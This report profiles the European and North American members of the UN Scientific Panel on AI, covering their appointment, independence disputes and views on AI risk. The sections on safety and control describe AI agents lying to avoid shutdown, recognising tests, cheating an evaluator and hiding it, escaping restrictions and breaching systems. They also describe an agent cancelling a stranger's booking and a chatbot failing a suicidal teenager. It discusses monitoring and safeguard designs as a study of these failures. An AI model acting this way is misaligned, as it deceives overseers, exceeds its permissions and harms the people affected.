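# The European and North American members of the UN Scientific Panel on AI

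## Who the fifteen members are and how they were appointed

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence is a body of 40 experts within the United Nations. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 to assess research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and appointed its members in February 2026 for three years. Fifteen of the 40 are nationals of states in the UN's Western European and Others Group (WEOG): nine from Western Europe, two from the United States, and one each from Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye. Most are computer scientists, but they also include a philosopher, two professors of physics and a researcher on children's lives online. Four of the fifteen hold posts at companies that build or sell AI. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the Panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

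### Mandate and selection

According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, Secretary-General António Guterres convened a 39-member advisory body for twelve months from October 2023 to recommend how the world might govern AI. The body proposed a standing scientific panel and a global dialogue among governments. Member states took up both ideas in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, and on 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus.

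The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Panel a narrow remit. The Panel synthesises existing research in one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add thematic briefs. It does not cover military AI and has no power to make or enforce rules. It presents the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and others, and its co-chairs can brief the Assembly up to twice a year. The Assembly may reconsider the terms of reference during a review of the Compact in 2027, so the Panel's future is unsettled even before the members' three-year terms end in February 2029.

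Anyone could apply through an open call that ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, or about 65 for every seat, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO reviewed the candidates, Guterres said in the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. He announced 40 names on 4 February 2026, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute that follows UN negotiations.

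The first criterion was expertise in AI and related fields, followed by an interdisciplinary perspective and a balance of regions and genders. Governments could nominate people, and the Secretary-General had to give those nominations "due consideration", but no seats were reserved for governments to fill. The resolution bars UN employees and allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. Germany, the United States and China each have two.

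The members first met on 3 March and elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs. They then held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. According to Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded, they released their Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced their first thematic brief, which was released on 21 September and covers a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing.

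### The vote on the appointments

Despite the consensus of August 2025, the United States asked on 12 February 2026 for a recorded vote on the list of members. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, gives the tally and the speeches.

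The American representative objected more to the Panel itself than to anyone on the list. She invoked sovereignty, called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and urged the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" a technology that will be central to economic and strategic competition. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries of the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and restated the bloc's demand for a fair part in shaping AI governance. Spain's representative answered the sovereignty objection most directly, saying that AI creates an interdependence that no state can govern alone.

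The charge of regulation is weak, because the Panel may not even recommend policies. The sovereignty objection is stronger. Governments created the Panel to provide shared evidence for their negotiations, so a state that wants no international negotiation on AI has reason to dislike the evidence-gathering too. Despite the vote, two US nationals, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the Panel as individuals.

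Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, the Russian member. Its representative cited his links to Russian institutions and his management post at a leading state-owned bank. Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and other states including Australia, Canada and Israel, called on all 40 members to uphold the Panel's independence. The United Kingdom asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

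### Which members belong to the group

The UN's five regional groups exist formally for electoral and ceremonial purposes, though some also coordinate on policy, according to its *Groups of Member States*. The "Others" in the Western European and Others Group (WEOG) are non-European states such as Australia, Canada, Israel and New Zealand. The group's eastern edge still roughly follows the Cold War division of Europe. Latvia, Poland and Russia belong to the Eastern European group, so Aleksandra Korolova, Piotr Sankowski and Neznamov are not among the fifteen, even though Latvia and Poland have been in the European Union since 2004.

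The United Nations' *Regional groups of Member States* describes the special status of three countries. Israel joined WEOG temporarily in 2000 and obtained a permanent renewal in 2004. Türkiye takes part in both WEOG and the Asia-Pacific group but counts only as a WEOG member in elections. The United States belongs to no regional group, but it attends WEOG meetings as an observer and the UN treats it as a WEOG member in elections. Counting Kumar, Palmer and the Turkish physicist Melahat Bilge Demirköz among the fifteen therefore follows the electoral convention.

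The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists each person's nationality but not their regional group, so the regional counts here are inferred by matching nationalities to the UN's list of regional groups. The Western European and Others Group (WEOG) has 15 members, the Asia-Pacific group 10, the African group 8, Latin America and the Caribbean 4, and Eastern Europe 3. WEOG, including the United States, makes up about 15% of UN member states and holds 37.5% of the seats. The resolution calls for geographical balance but sets no quota for any group.

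Nationality also understates the weight of Western institutions. At least eight members from other groups hold posts at universities in WEOG countries:

- Korolova and Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal are at Princeton, and Hoda Heidari of Iran is at Carnegie Mellon.
- Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt is at ETH Zürich, where Bernhard Schölkopf, one of the two Germans, is also a professor.
- Rita Orji of Nigeria works at Dalhousie in Canada, Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis at Washington University in St. Louis, and Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso at the University of Luxembourg.
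- Ressa is a professor at Columbia.

Princeton and ETH Zürich have each reached the limit of two members per affiliation. Some of the fifteen work abroad: a Finn at Cambridge, a Belgian in Vienna and an Italian in California.

### Posts and earlier advisory roles

The posts below come from the UN's list as of September 2026. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) gives the exact title Joëlle Barral held in February. The UN's list is the only source for Maximilian Nickel, Román Orús and Silvio Savarese, and company posts can change quickly. A dash means that no earlier role appears in the UN's list or in the rosters of the advisory bodies discussed below.

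| Member | Nationality | Post | Field | Earlier advisory role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Canada | Professor, Université de Montréal; Co-President, LawZero; founder of Mila | Machine learning | Chair, International AI Safety Report |
| Joëlle Barral | France | Senior director for research and engineering, Google DeepMind | AI research, healthcare, imaging, robotics | French Generative AI Commission |
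| Mark Coeckelbergh | Belgium | Professor, University of Vienna | Philosophy of technology, AI ethics | Policy adviser, no body named |
| Melahat Bilge Demirköz | Türkiye | Professor of physics, METU; Director, METU IVMER | Space radiation, partly with AI models | – |
| Anna Korhonen | Finland | Professor and Director, Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence, Cambridge | Language AI, human-centric AI | – |
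| Vipin Kumar | United States | Regents Professor, University of Minnesota | AI for scientific discovery | – |
| Sonia Livingstone | United Kingdom | Professor, London School of Economics | Children's rights in digital settings | Adviser on media literacy and digital rights, no body named |
| Qinghua Lu | Australia | Research Director, CSIRO | AI engineering, responsible AI | National and international AI safety work, no body named |
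| Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Research Director, Meta | Alignment and democratic governance of AI | – |
| Román Orús | Spain | Co-founder and chief scientific officer, Multiverse Computing; Professor, DIPC | Quantum computing and AI | – |
| Martha Palmer | United States | Computer science and linguistics, University of Colorado Boulder | Computational linguistics | – |
| Johanna Pirker | Austria | Professor, Technical University of Munich and Graz University of Technology | Computer science | – |
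| Lior Rokach | Israel | Professor, Ben-Gurion University | Machine learning for security and health | – |
| Silvio Savarese | Italy | Chief Scientist, Salesforce; Professor, Stanford | Agentic and generative AI | – |
| Bernhard Schölkopf | Germany | Professor, ETH Zürich | Machine learning, causal inference | Senior Adviser, International AI Safety Report |

The closest earlier counterpart to the Panel's work is the International AI Safety Report, a review of general-purpose AI that the UK commissioned after its 2023 AI Safety Summit. Bengio chairs it, and Schölkopf is listed as a Senior Adviser in both the first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Schölkopf's other institute, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, confirms both of his appointments in *ELLIS Institute PIs contribute to the International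 AI Safety Report 2026*. No other member of the fifteen is listed among the 2026 edition's named contributors.

That review also has an advisory panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations. None of the fifteen was on it in July 2025, when the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report* notice still listed Australia's seat as vacant. Among Panel members from other regions, Heidari belonged to the writing group of the review's 2025 edition, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil was a Senior Adviser in both years, and Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee to the advisory panel. The UN nominated Amandeep Gill, the under-secretary-general who now coordinates the Panel's secretariat.

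An adviser's name on the Safety Report is weak evidence of the adviser's opinions, because Bengio and colleagues state that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair or of any individual in the writing or advisory groups. They narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN Panel's broader work.

None of the fifteen sat on the High-level Advisory Body that proposed the Panel.

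### Independence and money

Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. Members are UN "experts on mission", a legal status with its own rules of conduct. Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The promise does not require anyone to give up a job, so Barral, Nickel, Orús and Savarese can serve while working for companies with a stake in the subject.

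In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026), Tony Oweke, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had earlier negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that a scientific body like the panel must be close enough to governments to be useful to them but independent enough to be credible. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) manages this through elaborate procedures. Governments help set its questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while scientists keep control of the assessment. Each cycle takes six to seven years. The AI Panel reports every year and doesn't need government approval, so it can work faster and more freely but has less time for review.

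Oweke recalls that during the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in the Panel's administration and more in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Independence from large technology companies was less controversial, yet Oweke counts four members with primary positions at big US technology firms. Judging by the UN's list, these are Barral at Google DeepMind, Nickel at Meta, Savarese at Salesforce and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia, who is not one of the fifteen, at Microsoft. Oweke also worries that the resolution left the Panel to write its own rules of procedure, whereas the climate body had a plenary of member states to write them.

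The secretariat is also a point of friction. According to Oweke, governments did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run it alone and preferred to draw on several UN agencies. In practice, that office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. As safeguards, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, the United Nations does not review or approve the findings, and staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on substance.

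The Preliminary Report names as donors the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropic funder. A week after its release, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that this disclosure was not enough. They point out that the Panel had published no amounts, no conditions, no split between money and help in kind, and no declarations of individual members' interests. They say that these omissions are not evidence of capture. Virginia Dignum, who wrote the paper with four others, had served on the High-level Advisory Body that proposed the Panel.

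Tucker and colleagues usefully compare the Panel with the European Medicines Agency, which puts individual disclosure forms in a searchable database, and the IPCC, which keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. They want the Panel to publish its members' disclosures and to add a conflict-of-interest committee with rules on when a member must step aside. Their suggestion that states might filter the Panel's findings is less persuasive, since neither the resolution nor the UN's account of the process gives governments any power of approval.

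The question of money came up again on 25 September, four days after the Panel's brief on the OpenAI incident, when the British newspaper Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026). Nafeez Ahmed reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies the Panel assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The headline named OpenAI and Anthropic. An acknowledged conflict does not show that anyone changed a finding, but without published declarations, outsiders have little way to judge how much such ties matter or which members they involve.

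### What members sign up to

The Preliminary Report lists all 40 members, but under its disclaimer the text represents "a broad consensus among its members" and no member has to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel's task includes documenting disagreement, and that a smoothed consensus hides where the experts differ. Their objection has merit, because the disclaimer shows that some disagreement was expected but not who disagreed or about what.

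A sentence in a Panel text therefore does not reliably show what any one of the fifteen thinks. Bengio's warnings about losing control of AI and Livingstone's work on children's rights appear under their own names. For some of the others, the jointly issued texts are the closest thing to a public position on advanced AI, and the disclaimer leaves them free to disagree with any given line.

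## Members who work on the safety and control of advanced AI

Yoshua Bengio, Bernhard Schölkopf, Qinghua Lu and Maximilian Nickel all do research relevant to why AI systems behave as they do and how people can keep control of them. Bengio is by far the most outspoken of the four, and Lu wrote a paper with him in September 2026. The best guide to Schölkopf's and Nickel's views is their fields of research.

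### What the Panel found about AI agents

In the United Nations Preliminary Report, the Panel states that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. It also reports growing evidence of deception, in which a system systematically misleads people or other agents about its knowledge, plans or capabilities. In laboratory tests, models have lied and cheated to avoid a shutdown. Some models can also recognise when someone is testing them, an ability called evaluation awareness. This undermines safety testing, because a model that recognises a test and can mislead its examiners may look safer than it will be in use. The Panel adds that current oversight methods do not reliably catch a model that is hiding its abilities or intentions.

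These findings are probably cautious. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, told reporters on 1 July that negotiation among 40 scientists had pulled the text towards the centre and away from the most alarming claims, according to the United Nations transcript of the briefing.

The Panel's September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, discusses a real case from between May and July 2026, in which AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations escaped their restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

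The Panel defines loss of control as the point when people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. People stopped these agents, but the Panel does not think this guarantees that they could stop more capable ones. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

The United Nations press release on the brief offers two interpretations of the incident. The first is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and safeguards lagged behind capabilities. The second, which the Panel considers more serious, is that the way companies now train agents can give them goals of their own, and the agents may then knowingly break safety rules and hide it. Bengio has been arguing for the second interpretation.

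### Bengio on goals nobody chose

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. LeCun disagrees with him about the dangers of advanced AI. In an older post, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio addressed objections he had met in debates with LeCun and elsewhere.

Bengio published his fullest recent account of the causes, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, ten days before the brief. It starts with the two stages in which companies train their models. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a vast body of human writing. People wrote those texts in pursuit of their own goals, so the patterns the model learns include goals. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns by trial and error, as developers adjust it to make highly scored behaviour more likely. They use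 this stage to teach models to reason, use software tools, and behave in ways that human raters approve of.

The problem starts with scoring a model on how well it pleases raters, a vague goal that it can achieve by flattering or misleading them as well as by helping. The familiar result is sycophancy, because an answer that tells people what they want to hear often scores better than a true one. The rewards stop when training ends, but the model keeps behaving as if it were still receiving them.

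An AI system trained to pursue goals may also come to pursue some that it was not directly rewarded for, such as staying in operation and gaining control over its surroundings, because these are useful for almost any other purpose. Researchers call them instrumental goals. Bengio says that words such as "seek" and "try" are shorthand for a mechanism, and that his argument does not require AI systems to have experiences.

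A wrong goal is more dangerous in a more capable agent. A trained agent searches, approximately, for the actions most likely to achieve its goals, and a larger model trained for longer searches better. If the goal is slightly wrong, a strong agent may find a loophole that a weak one might miss, and may also find a way to hide what it did. To predict how more capable agents will behave, Bengio advises asking what a rational goal-seeker would do.

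This step is the most open to doubt. Bengio calls his explanations hypotheses, and a more capable model may also be better at understanding what people want from it. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe two cases that fit this more hopeful possibility. Models from Anthropic broke into real systems during security tests that they had been told were simulations. An older model continued after concluding that its target was probably real, while a newer one, in a separate incident, reached the same conclusion and stopped. Two cases are weak evidence, but they count against any simple rule that more capable agents behave worse.

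### Acting before the evidence is complete

At the July briefing, Bengio explained why governments cannot wait until they know how fast AI will advance. AI capabilities may level off soon, which would give countries time to catch up with one another. They may also keep growing exponentially, and even faster once AI systems do most of the work of designing their successors. Some people at AI companies think that could happen in as little as 18 months to two years. Bengio said he was agnostic about which will happen, but that societies are unprepared for the faster growth and decision-makers need policies that work in either case.

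Waiting for evidence has a drawback because research is slow. He noted that studies of AI's effect on jobs take a year or two, and that the models have advanced by the time the studies appear. The Panel calls this the evidence dilemma. It is a good reason to prepare early, but it does not show which precautions are worthwhile.

As co-chair, Bengio declined to recommend any policy at that briefing, saying that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts. He is much blunter when speaking for himself. In September he called for guardrails like those on nuclear arms, The Korea Times reported in *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). A week later he told the Security Council that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks yet "offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

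In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the Panel's brief treated the OpenAI incident primarily as a failure of model alignment when it was a failure of corporate and environmental oversight. They think that talk of "loss of control" draws attention away from corporate liability, a tried and tested tool, and presents misconduct as a technical mystery that needs a technical fix.

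Bengio had answered much of this in his post of 11 September. He wrote that his choice of words was not meant to absolve developers, because the behaviour results from the path they have chosen, and better governance and a different way of training could correct it. He and his critics therefore agree about who is responsible but differ over how far better corporate conduct would solve the problem. Tucker and colleagues are right that a court does not need a theory of misalignment to hold a company liable. But if Bengio is right about training, a carefully supervised company that used the same methods would still produce agents inclined to look for ways around its rules.

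### Scientist AI

Bengio's remedy is a different kind of system, which he calls Scientist AI. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop it. Fortune (2025) described the system as a guardrail for AI agents that would give the probability that an answer is correct instead of a definitive answer. The Korea Times reported that the governments of Canada and Germany have since provided CAN$300 million. Germany is also a donor to the Panel.

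The core of the design is a "Predictor" that estimates whether statements about the world are true and has no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train and use it.

1. **Prepare the data.** Software labels most texts as things that somebody said. "Company X stated that its product is safe" becomes evidence that the company made the statement, and whether the product is safe remains an open question. The aim is for the Predictor to explain people's claims and goals without adopting them.
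2. **Train without a stake in the outcome.** The Predictor learns to approximate P(y | x, D), the probability that statement y is true given a context x and the training data D. Training never rewards it for what happens after someone uses a prediction, so it gains nothing by steering events.
3. **Check before acting.** Separate code, called a scaffold, makes any plans. The Predictor estimates the harm from a proposed action or answer, and the system withholds it if the risk is too far above the risk of doing nothing.

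The check in the last step compares log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it does not. If answering carries a 2% risk of harm and staying silent carries a 1% risk, the log-odds differ by about 0.7, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would stay silent.

Bengio and his co-authors prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that remains dangerous behind this guardrail. To cause a catastrophe, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such Predictors are a tiny fraction of all possible ones and that training does not favour them.

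The proof depends on those assumptions, and the rarity of dangerous Predictors is supported by argument rather than measurement. The paper sets requirements for preparing the data but does not provide a finished algorithm. Its guarantee does not cover misuse or honest mistakes. It also measures safety against what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data, so a hazard that the data do not reveal could go undetected.

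*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), a paper by outside researchers, calls the design an architectural bet that developers can channel growing capability into explanation and prediction instead of open-ended action. In the summary of Bengio's interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, the practical objections are that customers want agents and that Scientist AI is not one. Bengio replies that newer research shows how to turn the same honest Predictor into a capable agent without losing the safety guarantees. However, the proof described above covers only the Predictor, so his claim about the agent needs separate support.

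The other objection is that Scientist AI will arrive too late. The largest cloud companies will invest roughly $770 billion in 2026, according to a projection in the Preliminary Report, and LawZero's grant is tiny by comparison. Bengio argues that his design need not cost more than current ones and that developers could build it step by step.

### The call to leave frontier companies

On 8 October, Bengio (2026) addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that he had long played down the risks of AI because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and said ChatGPT had made this impossible. He asked employees of the leading companies to consider whether they were making the same mistake.

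Bengio grants that people inside AI companies have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the goal of releasing the next model. He rejects the arguments that the United States must get ahead of China and that one company must beat the others because only it will use the technology morally. He also does not expect sufficient regulation in time.

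He is also recruiting for LawZero, which he writes is short of time and people. His advice may still be right, but if the most careful employees leave and the companies carry on, fewer people inside will be able to object. Whether leaving helps therefore depends on how much influence those employees have.

### Lu and safeguards around the model

Qinghua Lu, who works on AI engineering at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, studies system-level assurance, which means gathering evidence that a whole AI system is safe, including the software, permissions and people around the model. Lu and Bengio illustrate the need for it with the case of an Australian who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up the waitlist for a gym class. Without being asked to, the agent cancelled the reservation of the person at the front, and it could not restore it. The harm would have been prevented if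 the agent had chosen a better method or if the booking system had checked whether the agent was allowed to cancel someone else's place.

In the architecture they propose, people first set the goals and limits and specify which decisions need human approval. A scaffold plans the agent's actions, and software called a harness controls which tools, information and networks the agent can access. Before any consequential step, independent checks test whether the agent has the authority to take it, whether the target is correct and what the consequences are likely to be. The harness can then allow the step, add controls, ask for a new plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safe alternative. A separate monitor receives a one-way copy of the agent's activity, so the agent has less chance of noticing the monitor or interfering with it.

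This design uses human oversight selectively, which fits the Panel's findings in the Preliminary Report. The Panel found that having a human reviewer at every step does not automatically improve results, and that people should concentrate on decisions involving high uncertainty, context or ethical judgement. It also found that nobody has yet turned oversight into a measurable requirement.

Lu and Bengio describe an architecture but do not report testing it. In the press release on the brief, Lu said that incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards have worked in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, but "may not be enough" as agents become more capable and harder to monitor. She and Bengio also want countries to collect safety evidence in compatible forms, because no single company or government sees enough failures to spot every pattern.

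### Schölkopf and Nickel

Bernhard Schölkopf is known for work on causality in machine learning. A model that learns to recognise cows from photographs taken in pastures may associate green grass with cows, do well on similar photographs, and then miss a cow on a beach. Causal representation learning is meant to avoid such failures. The model should use raw data such as pixels to learn separate variables for the animal, the background and the light, and how each affects the picture. It should then still recognise a cow when the background changes.

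The problem matters for safety because a system that behaves well in tests may not behave well in other conditions. The Scientist AI paper, which Bengio co-wrote, cites earlier work by Schölkopf when it notes that neural networks can be brittle on unfamiliar data.

The Panel also adapted a passage of the United Nations Preliminary Report from a 2025 essay by Schölkopf and Léon Bottou on why language models write fluently but get facts wrong. A model learns ways of transforming sentences, such as changing a name, a place or a tense. Most of these changes leave a sentence fluent, but far fewer leave it true. For example, a correct biographical sentence reads just as well with another person's name in it. This warning about unreliability does not depend on a model having hidden goals, and it does not commit Schölkopf to Bengio's account of misalignment.

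Maximilian Nickel works at Meta on alignment and the democratic governance of AI. Alignment researchers usually study whether a system does what its developers or users intend. Democratic governance also concerns whose intentions should count. This matters because, according to the Panel's figures, private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and they make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. Neither the Preliminary Report nor the press release on the brief attributes a view on loss of control to Nickel personally.

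### A fault in training, or a failure of safeguards?

The OpenAI incident is evidence for both explanations. Lu and Bengio report that an OpenAI team noticed some of the unauthorised activity in May but did not grasp its significance, and that the evaluations continued until security monitoring prompted a wider investigation on 19 July. Better monitoring could have ended the episode weeks earlier. They also quote the reasoning of an agent that recognised an action as outside its intended scope and decided to continue because its peers were doing it. A stronger barrier might have stopped that agent but would not have changed what it was trying to do.

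Bengio thinks such behaviour could become more severe as capabilities grow unless developers rethink the principles they use to train the most advanced models. Lu puts more weight on engineering, but she has not said that safeguards alone can contain a badly trained agent, and the paper she wrote with Bengio calls Scientist AI and system-level assurance complementary. Schölkopf and Nickel have not favoured either approach in the Panel's publications.

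The two approaches could still lead to different policies in the meantime. If layered safeguards can contain agents trained by today's methods, companies could keep using those methods and governments could focus on inspecting the safeguards. But the Panel leaves open the possibility that capable agents will learn to understand the safeguards and plan around them. In that case, each new layer would only delay failure, and companies would have to change how they train agents.

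## Members who work on rights, children, democracy and human skills

An AI system that does exactly what its developer wants can still do harm, for example if the developer wants it to keep lonely teenagers talking. The work of Mark Coeckelbergh, Sonia Livingstone, Anna Korhonen and Johanna Pirker is closer to this kind of problem than to loss of control. Coeckelbergh has written about both and is openly sceptical of the attention given to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

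### Coeckelbergh on what democracy needs

Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, thinks democracy needs more than elections. In an interview with the Belgian magazine Knack, *Europa moet niet proberen om Silicon Valley te kopiëren* (Hulstaert, 2026), he said it also needs informed citizens, shared facts and a public space where people can talk to one another. In UNRIC's *Belgian philosopher*, an interview after his appointment to the Panel, he added equality and freedom. He argued that big technology companies undermine equality because they have far more power than any citizen, and that the surveillance tools now available undermine freedom.

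*Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI* (Coeckelbergh, 2022), a step-by-step account of how AI can damage democracy, dates from November 2022, days before the release of ChatGPT. It starts from epistemic agency, a person's control over how they form and revise their beliefs. People express their beliefs when they vote or argue in public, so anyone whose beliefs have been manipulated has also lost political power, even if nobody interferes with the ballot.

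Fakes weaken this control by destroying trust. People who keep seeing convincing fakes stop trusting others and eventually their own eyes. They then need a machine, or the experts who run it, to distinguish what is real from what is fake, and whoever controls the machine gains power over what they believe. Coeckelbergh thinks this could lead to technocracy and perhaps to totalitarianism. He cites Hannah Arendt, who described how totalitarian movements maintain a fictitious world by lying consistently.

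Some of the damage can happen without lies, as when campaigns use personal data to target individual voters. Algorithms can also surround people with opinions they already hold, often without anyone intending it, which makes them less likely to see evidence that might change their minds. In *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy*, Coeckelbergh (2025) extends the argument to large language models, which can invent facts and produce what philosophers call bullshit, or talk that is indifferent to the truth.

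The argument is conceptual, and in 2022 he granted that deepfakes had had little political effect so far. The Panel has since collected evidence for the argument's early steps in the United Nations Preliminary Report. Researchers found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries in the year to July 2024. Extra training after the first stage made models up to 51% more persuasive, and false claims were as persuasive as true ones. In a laboratory experiment, one model optimised for persuasion moved opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. The Panel also describes a "liar's dividend", in which a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake because deepfakes exist.

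The later steps are less well supported. The Panel says science still poorly understands how individual conversations with AI add up to effects on society. A shift in opinion measured in a laboratory may not last until polling day. The Panel's most dramatic example is Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled an election, but how much a platform's algorithms contributed is still disputed.

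Coeckelbergh has gone further in recent interviews, using the word "technofascism" for private surveillance, targeted propaganda, a new militarism and the growing ties between big technology companies and political power. He told Hulstaert that he uses the word deliberately as rhetoric, to wake people up, and that he does not believe technology leads automatically to any outcome. He also said that technofascism needs no open force, because people submit to it through pleasure and convenience. That makes the theory hard to test, because if people's own choices count as evidence that they are being controlled, it is unclear what would count against it.

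### What he would change

Coeckelbergh wants developers to consider ethics from the start instead of waiting for regulators to correct them. He also thinks regulation is not enough. He wants Europe to build its own AI that meets high ethical standards and works well enough to be a credible alternative, and to stop trying to copy Silicon Valley. He criticises the European Commission for weakening its rules while the big companies grow more powerful. He does not divide those companies into good and bad ones, and complains that Anthropic trained a model on copyrighted material from his books without his permission.

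Before he joined the Panel, Coeckelbergh (2024) argued for international rules in *The case for global governance of AI*. He argues that the effects of AI cross borders, so national laws protect only those lucky enough to live under them. He responds to the objection that states will never give up sovereignty by saying that they already accept global rules for aviation and nuclear technology. He admits that the nuclear comparison is imperfect, partly because nuclear weapons need specific resources and may be easier to control.

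The Panel cannot propose such rules, and he has accepted that it will emphasise scientific expertise. He is less happy about the exclusion of military AI, and told Hulstaert that he had criticised it internally because leaving out military AI gives an incomplete picture.

### Coeckelbergh on superintelligence

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton have both argued that AI could threaten humanity's existence. In his 2024 paper, Coeckelbergh was very concerned about this view's influence on policy. He thought the view adds to the power of people like Altman, who create the problem and then claim to sell the solution. He also doubted that AI with human-level general intelligence would ever exist.

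But he argued that manipulation, bias, job losses and environmental damage are reason enough for global rules, whoever is right about superintelligence. When UNRIC asked him about the biggest risk, he named political risks and psychological ones such as addiction. He said the risk was "not so much about AI becoming conscious or taking over" as about harm to education and to vulnerable people, including children and the very lonely.

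He therefore ranks the danger well below others and doubts its premise, but he does not argue that it is impossible. His ranking is easier to defend than his doubts. Warnings about AI can be true even if Altman profits from them, as he may well do. Bengio's argument about loss of control also does not require AI to be conscious. Coeckelbergh noted in 2024 that scientists disagreed about whether AI progress would accelerate, but the Panel found in July 2026 that it had not slowed and was possibly speeding up.

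His latest book, *Artificial Religion* (Coeckelbergh, 2026), traces Western thinking about AI to religious stories and existential longings. These origins may help explain why the idea of a superior machine grips people, but they cannot show whether anyone will build one.

### Livingstone and the rights of children

Sonia Livingstone works on children's rights, a field whose main legal text is the 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The Convention protects children from exploitation and abuse, but it also gives them rights to information, expression, play and a say in decisions that affect them. Keeping every child away from a product to protect them can therefore restrict their other rights.

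The Panel takes a similar position in the United Nations Preliminary Report, arguing that banning minors from all generative AI would cut them off from useful applications in education and healthcare and would do nothing to protect adults. It wants companies to have legal incentives to make their systems safer. Because the Panel publishes by broad consensus, outsiders can't tell how much of this comes from Livingstone.

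It cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images manipulated into sexualised deepfakes. The Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks child sexual abuse material online, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025. The Panel also worries that conversational AI toys may displace the human contact young children need to develop.

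Companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, present a harder problem because they can reduce loneliness in the short term about as well as human contact does. But a system designed for engagement can also reinforce negative emotions and encourage dependence. The Panel recounts a mother's testimony to the US Congress that a chatbot drew her 14-year-old son into an intense, sexually explicit fantasy. When he disclosed severe distress, it stayed in character. It did not tell him that it was not human, suggest professional help or alert a guardian, and he later died by suicide.

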